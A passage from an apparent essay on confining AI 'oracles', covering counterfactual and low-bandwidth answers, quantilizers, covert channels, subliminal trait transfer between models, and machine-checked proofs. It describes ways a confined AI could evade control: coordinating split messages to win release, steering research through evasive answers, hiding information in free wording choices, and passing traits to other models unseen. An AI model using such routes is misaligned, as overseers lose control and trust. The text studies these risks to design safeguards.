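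Heitzig's own proposal lets the answer affect the outcome but doesn't let the oracle choose between answers. Suppose a founder asks how likely a start-up is to succeed, and forecasts of 10%, 80% and 90% would each come true. Any single answer helps decide the founder's future. Under the proposal, the oracle should instead report a set of probabilities, using a rule that its designers fix in advance. The rule selects the smallest set *C* such that, if people act on any part of *C*, the resulting probabilities are exactly those in *C*. Under some simplifying assumptions, this set is a range from the probability of success without any information to the probability the founder would reach by asking again after each answer.

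For the company, the rule would give a range from 6 to 10.5, because asking repeatedly produces 6, 7.8, 8.88 and so on towards 10.5. This range is less misleading than either end alone, but it may not help an investor much. The smallest set can also leave out good possibilities. In Heitzig's worked version of the start-up, where the chance of success without information is 40%, the smallest set contains 10% but neither 80% nor 90%. A variant that must include every self-fulfilling forecast gives the whole range from 10% to 90%.

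### Holtman's blank screen

The independent researcher Koen Holtman wanted the benefit of erasures without losing any answers. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) describes an oracle that can only display text on a screen, and whose erasures happen only inside its model. The oracle learns a model of the real world from its observations, then makes an altered copy in which people always see a blank screen. It works out which text would best predict events in the altered world and displays that text in the real one. People read every answer, and the oracle compares possible answers inside its model instead of waiting for a judge.

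The real screen is never blank, so the oracle has no record of what people do when it is. Armstrong and O'Rourke's design provides that evidence by erasing answers at random. Holtman suggested learning instead from occasions when people received the answer to another question, which told them nothing about the present one. That should work when the questions are unrelated, but a drug company that asks about the same compound every week would have few such occasions, because each answer contains information about the next.

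*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a similar idea, in which people ask a predictor how probable an event is, assuming the predictor's output is deleted at once. It warns that if this assumption contradicts the training data, any probability could look valid. In both proposals, the answer's safety depends on how well the system understands a situation that never arises. Holtman's design also still has the problem of the second oracle, since people in the imagined world might respond to a blank screen by asking another oracle.

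### Influence without a motive

The counterfactual oracle had no reason to raise the company's profit, but its forecast raised it from 6 to 7.8. The hospital chatbot in Sichuan also had no plan to reduce prescriptions. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) explained when removing a motive is enough to make a system safe. They studied systems trained to ignore any reward that comes from changing some sensitive part of the world, such as users' political beliefs. Such a system has no incentive to manipulate those beliefs but may still change them as a side effect. It is safe only if the beliefs are what they called stable, meaning that unintended effects are unlikely to do harm.

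They drew a comparison with a puzzle box, which comes apart easily when pressed in the right places but survives random fumbling, or even use as a mallet. They suggested that political beliefs might be fairly stable in this sense, because most people can think for themselves and others pull them in many directions. They left open how to prove that something is stable.

Frightened depositors' behavior would probably change in response to a forecast. If a counterfactual oracle's honest forecast was that a bank run would happen even with its answer unread, publishing that answer could bring the run forward or make it worse. The newspaper could decide not to print the forecast, but someone would have to read it to make that decision.

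## Answers of only a few bits

A counterfactual oracle can write answers of any length, because its safety depends on having no reason to misuse them. Operators who doubt they can control an oracle's motives could instead limit the length of its answers, measured in bits. One bit settles a question with two possible answers, and *k* bits can pick out one of 2^*k* possibilities, so ten bits can identify one item on a list of 1,024.

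Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom discussed such a limit, output throttling, in *Thinking inside the box*. Their oracle might be limited to answering "yes", "no" or "undetermined". It could not then describe the diseases it would cure if released, or overwhelm its operators with evidence. But they warned that repeated answers of "undetermined" could still steer research. Suppose the drug company asks whether each of forty proteins plays a part in the lung disease. Experiments cannot easily refute "undetermined", and the chemists will probably turn to the proteins with clearer answers. After a year, they may have dropped a promising line of work without receiving a false answer.

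### A list of permitted answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke developed the idea into the low-bandwidth oracle. Its operators write a list of permitted answers, and the oracle can only pick one. Armstrong and O'Rourke still assumed, pessimistically, that some message would lead people to release the system, but the operators leave that message off the list. To allow more general answers, the operators can estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and permit only shorter answers.

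People read every answer, and later events determine the reward. In one example, *L* is a list of companies, and the oracle has to name the one whose shares will do best over the next week. When the week is over, it receives

*R*(*o*) = (|*L*| − *r*(*o*)) / (|*L*| − 1)

where |*L*| is the number of companies and *r*(*o*) is the rank of the one it named. The best company earns it a reward of 1 and the worst a reward of 0. The oracle must care only about the reward for its next answer. If it cared about its total over many questions, it could give a series of answers that are harmless one by one but together lead to its release.

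Since people read the answers, a forecast can still make itself come true. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommended questions that are "top answer preserving", which means that the best answer is the same whether or not the oracle speaks. If ∅ is a blank answer, the condition is

argmax E[*R*(*o*′) | *o* = ∅] = argmax E[*R*(*o*′)]

The left side is the answer that would have scored best if the oracle had given no answer, and the right side is the answer that scores best when people read it.

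An oracle that only names a company can still change which company is most profitable. The 26 fictional companies in the counterfactual experiment would make profits from 0 to 25 without an announcement. Suppose the oracle has to name the most profitable one, and being named raises a company's profit by 3%. A company that would have made 24 then makes 24.7, which is still below 25, so only one answer can be right. If being named raises profit by 30%, a company that would have made 20 makes 26 and comes first. Any of six companies could then be the correct answer, depending on which one the oracle names.

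Some useful questions have answers with no obvious score. If a foundation asks which of several research projects is most likely to succeed, it cannot tell afterwards whether another choice would have been better. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggested funding both the oracle's choice and a project picked at random, then rewarding the oracle according to how much better its choice turns out than the random one. Judges can compare the two projects by impression, so nobody has to define success in advance. However, the foundation has to fund a second project, and the oracle may learn to choose projects that only look good to the judges.

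The list also has to cover every combination of messages that people will read together. Suppose the operators trust any 5-bit message but have a question with 1,024 possible answers. They might ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the last five. Each oracle chooses from 32 messages that the operators consider safe, but the staff read the two messages together, and nobody has examined the 32 × 32 = 1,024 possible pairs. Each oracle could supply half of a dangerous message if that would get both released. The arrangement is safe if the operators can check and reward the first half before they ask for the second. Short answers therefore work best for problems that break into small parts, each of which people can verify before going on.

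### How much harm a short answer could do

A simple calculation illustrates why a few bits are so much safer than many. Suppose that dice choose one of the 2^*k* possible messages, and that the message leads to disaster with probability *e*. If *d*(*m*) is the probability of disaster after message *m*, then *e* is the average of all these probabilities:

*e* = (1/2^*k*) × Σ *d*(*m*)

The probabilities therefore add up to 2^*k* × *e*, and no single one can be larger than their total:

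max *d*(*m*) ≤ 2^*k* × *e*

Even a malicious oracle that knew which message was worst could not exceed this limit. If *e* is one in a billion, a 10-bit answer has at most about a one-in-a-million chance of causing disaster. For 20 bits the limit is about one in a thousand. For 30 bits it is slightly more than 1, so the calculation no longer rules out that one of the billion possible messages is certain to cause disaster, though a 30-bit answer may still be safe.

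Several answers count as one long answer, so *n* answers of *k* bits amount to *nk* bits. If *e* is still one in a billion for a whole series of random answers, a company that asks one yes-or-no question every working day loses the guarantee after six weeks, or 30 answers. If "undetermined" is also allowed, it loses the guarantee after 19 answers, because three choices repeated 19 times give more than a billion possible series. Operators could count each answer separately if they were sure that the oracle cared only about its next reward. The bound is useful because it holds whatever the oracle's motives are.

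It assumes that nothing else leaks from the system and that the operators know *e*. They could hardly measure a risk so small, since it would take about three billion random trials without a disaster to be 95% confident that *e* was below one in a billion. The trials would also have to mislead the staff into believing that the oracle chose each recommendation, because *e* has to describe what happens when they believe that, and they would ignore a recommendation they knew came from dice.

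The operators would have to estimate *e* from what they know about the options. A drug company, for example, may know a good deal about a library of compounds that it has already made and handled safely. If it has examined every compound closely enough to know the worst one, it doesn't need the bound. The bound is most useful when the operators understand the average risk of a list that is too long to examine item by item.

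### Random choices among good options

Jessica Taylor arrived at much the same calculation while looking for a safer kind of agent. *New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), summarises the proposal, which Taylor presented in 2016. MIRI is the later name of the institute that Karnofsky had criticised. An agent that always takes the action with the highest expected score can do great damage if the score leaves out something people care about. In MIRI's example, an agent that has to make money on the stock market doesn't take into account whether it causes a crash.

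Taylor's alternative is a quantilizer. It starts from a distribution of ordinary actions, such as those a person might take, weighted by how likely they are. It ranks them by expected score and picks one at random from the top fraction *q*. No action can become more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was in the original distribution, so the expected harm cannot grow by more than that factor. Picking from the top tenth, for example, makes the expected harm at most ten times as large. This limit applies to every kind of harm, including kinds the designers never thought of. Taylor also showed that no other strategy with the same guarantee achieves a higher expected score.

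With *q* = 1/1,024, the factor is 2^10, the same as for an oracle that chooses among 1,024 messages. But a quantilizer's answer can be long, such as a hundred-page plan for a clinical trial. If the quantilizer picked the plan at random from the best thousandth of those that competent people would write, the expected harm would be at most a thousand times that of an ordinary plan. The plan's length matters less than how much freedom the system had in choosing its contents, and an oracle that composes a hundred pages as it likes has far more freedom than the quantilizer.

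MIRI acknowledged that quantilizers depend heavily on the starting distribution, and nobody has an exact description of what competent people would do. Quantilizers also work poorly when they choose repeatedly. Two picks from the top tenth can make a harmful combination a hundred times as likely, just as two short messages make one longer message. Quantilizers do badly too where ordinary actions already tend to turn out either very well or very badly. For instance, some ordinary clinical trials injure people, and a thousandfold increase in that risk would be intolerable.

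### What ten bits can buy

An oracle limited to ten bits can still give a useful answer. Suppose the drug company has 1,024 candidate compounds whose quality follows a normal distribution. Ten bits are enough to identify the best one, which on average lies about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, equivalent to an IQ of about 148. For large numbers of candidates, the gain from picking the best of *N* approaches √(2 ln *N*) standard deviations. Since *k* bits can identify one of *N* = 2^*k* candidates, the gain grows roughly as the square root of the number of bits.

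| Bits | Options | Average quality of the best option, in standard deviations above the mean | Limit on the risk if *e* is one in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.6 | 2 in a billion |
| 5 | 32 | 2.1 | 32 in a billion |
| 10 | 1,024 | 3.2 | about 1 in a million |
| 20 | about 1 million | 4.9 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 30 | about 1 billion | 6.1 | no guarantee |

Each extra bit doubles the upper limit on the risk but adds less to the gain than the one before. Going from ten bits to twenty improves the chosen compound by about 1.7 standard deviations and makes the limit a thousand times higher. An operator can therefore get much of the benefit of choice from very short answers.

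The table assumes that the oracle predicts every compound's quality perfectly. If its predictions correlate with true quality at only 0.5, the gain from ten bits falls by half, to 1.6 standard deviations. Quality also may not follow a bell curve. If one compound in the library would cure the disease and the rest are useless, a ten-bit answer that identifies that compound is as valuable as the cure.

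The oracle also can't choose a compound that isn't on the list. Chemists or a weaker AI system that the company trusts would have to write the list, because a list written by the oracle would be part of its output. This is a severe restriction compared with the printed page of ten new structures. Chemists often estimate that there are around 10^60 possible drug-like molecules, so specifying one takes about 200 bits and specifying ten takes about 2,000. Picking ten compounds from the library of 1,024 takes only about 78 bits, but even that is far beyond the point where the illustrative guarantee runs out.

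Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, tested how much ten bits can help on problems that have no list of options. They used two Anthropic models from the same generation, the small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the much stronger Opus 4.5. Haiku attempted a problem, wrote ten yes-or-no questions about its solution, and revised its work after Opus answered them. An ordinary answer from Opus would have taken roughly 2,700 to 18,000 bits, depending on the benchmark.

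On problems that Haiku had got wrong and a stronger model had got right, the ten answers let Haiku correct 23% to 72% of its mistakes on easier benchmarks and 7% to 38% on harder ones. The 72% comes from only twelve problems. But on many of the benchmarks, Haiku did nearly as well when it answered its own questions. In geometry, it corrected 37% of its mistakes with Opus's answers and 28% with its own. In algebra, its own answers worked slightly better. On a set of very hard expert questions, Opus's answers raised the figure only from 6.5% to 7.9%, even though Opus could see the correct solution. Most of the apparent benefit of the ten bits therefore came from Haiku checking its own work.

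Better questions might make the bits more useful. When Opus wrote the questions as well as the answers, Haiku corrected 52% of its programming mistakes instead of 38%. But if Opus were the confined system, its questions would also count as output, and the total would exceed ten bits. Allowing a hundred questions brought only small and inconsistent gains. Rinberg and colleagues thought that no series of yes-or-no questions would help a small model that couldn't work out the first five decimal places of √17. In principle, seventeen questions would be enough, since each could halve the range of possible values, but the small model would have to think of asking them.

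Rinberg and colleagues studied such short answers partly for security. If a data centre lets out only a limited number of bits, a thief cannot copy a large model through the connection. They suggested that the most capable model might send only yes-or-no answers to a weaker one, which would write the text that customers read. This would also limit the stronger model's influence. On present evidence, however, customers would get something much closer to the weaker model's work than to the stronger one's. The researchers tested only problems with verifiable answers, so it is unclear whether the arrangement would work for advice.

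Short answers are best suited to choices among options that people have already vetted. An oracle could choose which of a thousand existing compounds to test next, which of five approved drugs to try on a patient, or whether to stop a trial early. For jobs like these, it seems a capable system can be useful without gaining dangerous influence, as long as the operators can close every other channel and don't ask too often. A bad choice from a vetted list might waste a year and a lot of money, but it would be hard to cause a catastrophe that way.

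Explanations, designs and computer code need far more bits, because their value lies in details that nobody listed beforehand. A chemist who receives only a compound's number on a list doesn't learn why it should work and can't check the reasoning for mistakes. A doctor might reasonably refuse to treat a patient on the basis of such an answer. Customers who want an explanation or a program will look for a system with a wider channel.

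### Free choices inside an answer

Even for a suitable question, the operators have to count everything an answer can convey. The confinement problem, which Chalmers mentioned as an older version of the difficulty with AI, requires the same accounting. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, imagined a customer who runs somebody else's program on confidential data and wants to be sure that the program won't pass the data to the program's owner. The customer could isolate the program totally by forbidding it to call any other program, but Lampson considered this impractical.

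One of Lampson's examples was the bill for running a program, which the program's owner has to receive. The program could use the amount to convey some of the customer's data. Lampson called the bill a legitimate channel because it has a proper purpose. If bills have to follow a fixed form, the program can convey only "a few bits or tens of bits" this way. To eliminate the leak, Lampson proposed that customers calculate the bill themselves from published prices, though the owner could still refuse the job.

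Covert channels, which nobody meant to carry information, are harder to close. For example, one program can change how fast a shared computer runs, and another can observe the change. Lampson noted that any effect greater than zero, however small, can carry information reliably, though perhaps very slowly. The operators could make the computer's behaviour uniform, or accept a leak and limit its rate. Lecture slides from Purdue University summarise a 1975 reply by Steven Lipner, who thought that the other channels could be closed with little loss of efficiency, but that closing covert ones seemed to impose an unreasonable loss of performance. That loss would matter less for an oracle that answers one question a day, whose operators could release every answer at noon, however long the calculation took.

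Lampson also required that a confined program retain no information from one use to the next. This rule would help with an oracle too, since a system without memory has more trouble spreading a plan over many answers. Such a plan would still be possible, because the next question may reveal the previous answer.

Lampson worried about secrets reaching a program's owner, while an oracle's operators worry about its influence on them, but both can count the bits in the same way. An answer has spare capacity if choices that leave it equally acceptable can carry information beyond what people asked for. Suppose a report answering a yes-or-no question contains fifty places where either of two wordings would do. The report then has 2^50 possible versions, about a quadrillion, that answer the question equally well, so the choice among them can carry 50 bits in addition to the one bit the question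 needed.

A fixed format removes those 50 bits. The oracle returns the number of an option, and ordinary software that the operators trust prints the corresponding sentence. The oracle can still choose freely among equally good options. If eight compounds are equally promising, it can name any of them without giving a worse answer, so three of its ten bits are spare. The company could have the oracle pass all eight to trusted software, which would pick one at random and show the staff only that one. This borrows the quantilizer's random choice. The oracle could still misreport which compounds are equally good.

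For longer answers, operators have to decide how much usefulness to give up. A standard form with a few numbers and tick boxes might be enough for a toxicity report. To write an essay on why a drug failed, the AI needs to be free to choose what to mention, in what order and with what emphasis, and each of these choices adds to the answer's spare capacity.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

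Experiments on language models suggest that free choices can carry information even when no one intends them to. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through data with no apparent connection to it. In the original experiment, as summarised in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026), the researchers told a "teacher" model that it loved owls and had it produce sequences of numbers. They filtered out anything that referred to the trait, then trained a "student", a fresh copy of the same model, on the remaining numbers. Asked for its favourite animal, the student chose owls 48 percentage points more often than before. When earlier training had made the teacher broadly harmful, a student trained on its numbers became harmful too, even after the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations.

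Gisler and colleagues tested whether ordinary wording could do the same. Their teacher models paraphrased sentences on subjects such as microscopes and software updates, and another model discarded any paraphrase that changed the meaning. Training on about 10,000 of these paraphrases raised the student's preference for dolphins by 19 points and for eagles by 11. Elephants and wolves gained only two or three points, and the effect for owls could have been chance. The preference for dolphins rose by 18 points even when the original sentences insulted dolphins and the paraphrases kept the insults. Since the content of the sentences made little difference, the trait must have passed mainly through the teacher's wording.

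One explanation is that the student starts out as a copy of the teacher's original model. Training it to imitate any of the teacher's output moves its internal settings towards the teacher's, and similar settings may produce similar behaviour on unrelated subjects. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) found that five tokens (words or fragments of words) in each example accounted for about 70% of the measured difference between a biased model and a neutral one. Each example can contribute little because small differences accumulate. In *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026), a measure of the transferred trait rose from 2.0 to 8.5 as the training set grew from 10,000 to 60,000 examples.

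A model may influence another model that is trained on its choices, even if it writes none of the training text. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) had a neutral student model produce number sequences and a judge model with a favourite animal choose between them. Training the student on the judge's choices moved it towards that animal, clearly for cats and lions and less so for pandas. The judge picked the best and the worst of five sequences, which allows 20 results, so each choice carried about 4.3 bits, although Magistrali and colleagues describe it as a single bit. A training set held up to 30,000 choices, or about 130,000 bits. An oracle that may only pick from short lists could send as much if people consulted it often enough and trained another system on its answers.

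The judge in that experiment had an unusual advantage, because the researchers scored each sequence by how much more likely it was under the biased judge than under a neutral one. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) instead used a judge's full score, as developers often do in reinforcement learning. They detected transfer in 17 of 48 settings, and the shifts were small, often changing the relative likelihood of two animals' names by only a few per cent. They detected no transfer when the judge came from a different model family from the student. But when they used judges that favoured rude, harsh or persuasive answers, some of those tendencies appeared in the student's answers.

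Other researchers doubt that the effect is robust. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, traced it to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a training method that adds a small set of adjustable numbers to a model and leaves the rest unchanged. The effect disappeared when they adjusted the whole model. It also depended on context. One student was trained with a standard sentence that introduced it as Qwen, Alibaba's model. When the same sentence preceded the question, the student named wolves in about 50% of its answers. Without the sentence, the figure was 13%, close to the 9% before training. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, also found the effect typically absent when training adjusts the whole model. They could restore it with low-rank training or with penalties on large changes, and more data made it stronger.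 Developers routinely use such methods, so the effect may occur in practice even if it is fragile.

Filters that look for a trait can miss it, but other checks may show that something is unusual. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) reports that unsafe habits passed between agents through filtered records of their work, including in models with 14 billion and 32 billion parameters. A simple program that counted words could perfectly separate the biased teacher's records from those of an ordinary model. The biased teacher's plans were about 9 to 14 words long, compared with about 65 for the ordinary model. A developer who compared the two would have known that they differed, but not that the difference was related to safety.

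Subliminal learning is evidence about models that train on another model's output. It is weak evidence about a chemist who reads one report, since a person would not come to love owls by reading ten thousand lists of numbers. But an output channel can lead to other AI systems as well as to people. The drug company might train a cheaper model on several years of its oracle's reports, after chemists had checked every report and found nothing wrong. Starting from another developer's model would probably reduce the risk of passing on a hidden bias, since most of the clear transfers have been between copies of the same model. The company would also do well to test the oracle itself for unwanted traits, because reading the reports might never reveal them.

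## Outputs that a computer can check

A mathematical proof can run to millions of lines, but people may need to know only whether it is correct, which a computer can check. If operators write the statement to be proved and nobody reads the proof, people receive a single bit, which is whether the proof passed. Any extra information hidden in the proof reaches only the checking program. A checked proof is a verified output, which people use only after it passes a check that does not rely on trusting the system that made it. It is perhaps the best candidate for an output that is both long and safe.

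### How a proof checker works

A proof checker is a program that reads a statement and a proposed proof, both in a formal language, and accepts or rejects the proof. Suppose an operator wants an AI system to prove that the sum of two even numbers is always even.

1. The operator writes the statement: if *m* = 2*a* and *n* = 2*b* for whole numbers *a* and *b*, then there is a whole number *c* with *m* + *n* = 2*c*.
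2. The system proposes *c* = *a* + *b* and gives the steps *m* + *n* = 2*a* + 2*b* = 2(*a* + *b*).
3. The checker compares each step with a short list of logical rules, the accepted axioms and the theorems it has already checked. The first step substitutes equal quantities, and the second uses the distributive law.
4. The checker confirms that the steps lead to the operator's exact statement, and accepts the proof.

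If the system had written 3(*a* + *b*), no rule would have allowed the step, and the checker would have rejected the proof. The result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or why. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argued that writing proofs therefore suits language models. If a model makes up an invalid step, the checker rejects the proof and the model has to try again. The checker is a small program that people have verified.

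Mathematicians used such checkers long before AI could write the proofs. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) gives the example of the four-colour theorem, that any flat map can be coloured with four colours without giving neighbouring regions the same colour. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken's 1976 proof relied on computer calculations that nobody could check by hand. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a version of about 60,000 lines for the checker Rocq. Many mathematicians now use another checker, Lean.

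Operators still have to trust the checker, the axioms and the definitions. A hostile system might look for a flaw in the checker that lets it prove something false. Using several checkers written by different programmers makes this harder, because the same false proof would have to get past all of them. A Lean file can also run other commands during compilation, so operators of a confined system should compile it on an isolated machine.

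### Programs that come with a proof

George Necula applied the idea to software in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997). Necula considered a computer owner who wants to run a stranger's program without having to trust the stranger or monitor everything the program does. The procedure is as follows:

1. The owner publishes a safety policy, such as a rule that programs may use only their own part of the computer's memory.
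2. The stranger supplies a program and a proof that it obeys the policy.
3. Trusted software on the owner's computer goes through the program's instructions and works out what would have to be true for the program to obey the policy.
4. A proof checker tests whether the stranger's proof establishes exactly that.
5. If it does, the owner can run the program at full speed without monitoring it.

If somebody alters the program in transit, either the proof fails or the altered program still obeys the policy. The program could equally come from an AI system.

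However, a program still acts after it passes the check, and its author can make it do anything the policy allows. Suppose the drug company's AI system writes the software for a laboratory robot and proves that the software never touches another program's memory. The robot could still mix two chemicals that explode. To prevent that, the company would need a policy about chemicals.

### A counterexample that passed the checkers

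In December 2026, Anthropic published a solution by its model Claude to the invariant subspace problem, which had been open for decades. The problem concerns Hilbert spaces, which have lengths and angles like those of ordinary geometry but can have infinitely many dimensions. A rotation of ordinary space leaves one line, its axis, in place. The problem is whether every bounded linear operator on a Hilbert space similarly maps some closed subspace into itself, apart from the zero point and the whole space. Claude constructed an operator that maps no such subspace into itself.

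*GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) shows what an outsider has to do to rely on such a result. The auditors rebuilt the proof without running any of Anthropic's scripts. Three checkers, written in C++, Rust and Lean, accepted the proof, which used only Lean's three standard axioms. The auditors also expanded every definition in the statement to confirm that it concerned Hilbert spaces rather than the wider class of Banach spaces, for which mathematicians found counterexamples in the 1980s. Finally, they deleted the word "closed" from the statement, which makes it false, and confirmed that the proof no longer passed.

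Two preprints from 2023 had claimed the opposite answer. The formal proof shows that both are wrong, and nobody had to weigh Claude's reputation against their authors'. The hardest part of the audit was reading the statement, which is far shorter than the proof. A formal proof that answers a question of pure mathematics people have posed themselves comes very close to a useful output that a hostile system could not misuse.

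### What the proofs about 123 libraries cover

Proofs about software are usually much longer than proofs in mathematics because programs have so many cases. Experts needed 20 person-years to verify seL4, the core of a small operating system. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries (collections of code that other programs use). The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

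Each proof started from a fuzz test, a small program that feeds a library large amounts of random data to see whether it crashes. The team compiled the test and the library into one program for RISC-V, an open processor design. Claude then had to prove roughly this:

*For every input smaller than 64 MB, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check.*

A proof can cover every possible input of that size, which no amount of testing could do because the number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits.

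The guarantee applies to 239 entry points, the places where the fuzz tests feed in data. It assumes that the program does one thing at a time, has a fixed amount of memory, and runs on a processor and a version of Linux that behave like the team's mathematical models of them. It doesn't cover larger inputs, other ways of using the library or other processors. It also doesn't generally cover whether the library gives the right answer, so an image library that turned every picture upside down could still satisfy the theorem.

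OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports a total of about 180 million lines of proof, none of which a person has to read. A program of 18,000 instructions needed about 600,000 lines, ten times as many as the proof of the four-colour theorem. Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed. Where it had to repair a library first, the proof covers only the repaired version, not the copies already in use. Claude couldn't prove some of the targets.

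Claude had little opportunity to do harm through the proofs, because people had written the libraries and the tests that determined what to prove. It had more freedom with the repairs, since they changed code that other people would run. A proof that a repaired library never crashes does not rule out that the repair changed something else.

### Bugs outside the proof

A proof covers only its specification, the precise statement of what a program must do. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attack on lean-zip, a file-compression program that ten AI agents had written and verified. One of its main theorems, slightly simplified, is

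decompress(compress(*x*)) = *x*

for any data *x* smaller than a gigabyte. The article's author removed the proofs, so that a Claude agent would not know that anybody had verified the code, and had it search for bugs. In nearly 106 million test runs, the agent found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found two bugs elsewhere.

One bug was in the part that opens ZIP archives, which had no proofs. A 156-byte file that falsely declares several exabytes of contents makes the program request more memory than the computer has and crash. The other bug was in the Lean runtime, C++ software that every Lean program depends on. The proofs relied on the runtime being correct. The article compares this to CompCert, a verified compiler. In 2011, researchers reported finding bugs in its unverified front end but none in its verified optimisation stages.

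These results are encouraging for verification where people apply it, but a specification can leave out a program's purpose. A program that returned every file unchanged would satisfy the theorem above without compressing anything. Lean-zip's developers avoided this mistake by also proving facts about its compression method, but a hurried customer who read only the one theorem might overlook the omission.

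A system that writes both the statement and the proof has more room to mislead. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports that about 38 of 290 machine-checked files from OpenAI (13%) did not state the theorem that the accompanying paper claimed. These mismatches were presumably not attempts to deceive, but the checker could not detect them because the paper is not part of its input.

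In mathematics, somebody can fix this by comparing the statement with the problem, as the auditors of the invariant subspace proof did. This is much harder for software, where a full specification often doesn't exist and may run to hundreds of pages when it does. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) describes bugs in which software breaks implicit rules about how it should work. For example, an online shop shouldn't let customers order minus three shirts and collect a refund, but nobody can prove that the software follows this rule unless someone has written it down.

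Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that making proofs easier to produce has moved the difficulty to specifying and modelling the program.

Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, had a model formalise one of Anthropic's own programs and received 16 proposed fixes. The bugs were real, but finding them did not establish that the rest of the program was correct. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, guesses that AI has multiplied the amount of software by ten and the amount of "formally verified" software by perhaps a thousand. Verified programs were once rare enough for reviewers to check that what had been proved was worthwhile, but reviewers can't do that for a thousand times as many. Keles wants developers to name the properties they have proved instead of calling software verified.

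Operators could also ask the AI system to write the specification, and many will, because writing one is tedious. But then they have to judge whether its suggestions express what they want, so they are reading its advice again.

### True results that do harm

A specification can be flawed even if a program follows it perfectly. HAWK was a proposed American standard for digital signatures, which let a computer confirm who sent a message, and it was meant to withstand quantum computers. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced in July that researchers using Claude Mythos Preview had found a much better way to attack it. The weakness was in the method itself, so a program proved to follow HAWK's rules exactly would still have had it.

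*Claude found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic algorithms* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the attack effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys and took 60 hours and about $100,000 to find. No systems in use were at risk, and *Le modèle d'IA Claude Mythos d'Anthropic met en évidence une faiblesse* records that HAWK immediately left the standards competition. The finding was useful because it came before anybody depended on HAWK. A similar flaw found in a method already in use could have helped criminals.

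That happened, at least in part, a few months later. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and were unrelated to the newer American standards for resisting quantum computers. They had informed the US government and did not publish their methods.

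Checking that these results are correct does not make them safe. A machine-checked proof would, if anything, make a stolen attack more valuable, because the thief could be sure that it worked. The danger comes from who learns the result and what they do with it, so it exists even if the model has no aims of its own. Operators therefore have to decide which questions to ask and who may see the answers, as well as check that the answers are true.

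Anthropic and OpenAI restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. Ma (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*, called their joint statement rare. Two close rivals withheld an impressive result, which is some evidence against the view that competition always widens outputs. But they kept looking for weaknesses, because early discovery gives defenders time to respond. They also moved the replacement of their own vulnerable systems forward from several years away to the first half of 2027. The public did not learn the methods or which algorithms were weak, but the news that weaknesses existed was enough to support an urgent call for everyone else to switch too.

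### Proofs that nobody has read

In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Dupré (2026), in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*, reported that the proof filled more than 250,000 pages and that Alpöge had released it as Lean code without a written paper. Novaknown reported that by the end of the month six checkers had accepted the proof's 17.4 million lines, but no human had read it.

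The single bit "proved" is valuable here because mathematicians had already shown that many other theorems follow from the Riemann hypothesis, and all of those are now established. But mathematicians also want to know why the hypothesis is true, which the checkers can't show. In September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, had made a similar complaint in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI could solve major problems, but argued that solving them is only a proxy for the real goal, understanding. They thought AI companies were harming mathematics by treating famous problems as benchmarks.

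A short result that is easy to check may still bring little understanding. The Jacobian conjecture held that a function built from polynomials must be reversible if it multiplies volumes by the same non-zero factor everywhere. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* describes a counterexample in three dimensions that fits into one social media post. The function's Jacobian determinant, which is this factor, is always −2, yet the function sends several points to the same place. Mathematicians could easily confirm this. But in The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI’s solution to a math mystery*, the mathematician Andrew Blumberg distinguished proving a theorem from finding a single counterexample, which teaches very little.

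Developers have responded by publishing explanations. For another of Claude's results, Anthropic (2026) released a formal proof, Claude's paper, a shorter informal version and Claude's account of how it found the argument. Claude later revised the paper to make the proof clearer. The mathematician Cătălin Badea wrote a step-by-step walkthrough of the construction for the invariant subspace problem.

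An explanation reopens the advice channel that the checker had closed. Someone who reads Claude's account learns which ideas it considered promising and may spend years pursuing them. The checker doesn't test these remarks, so a system could steer research without proving anything false. In pure mathematics, this would probably only waste time. The damage could be worse if engineers asked why a proved design works and then applied the explanation to unproved designs.

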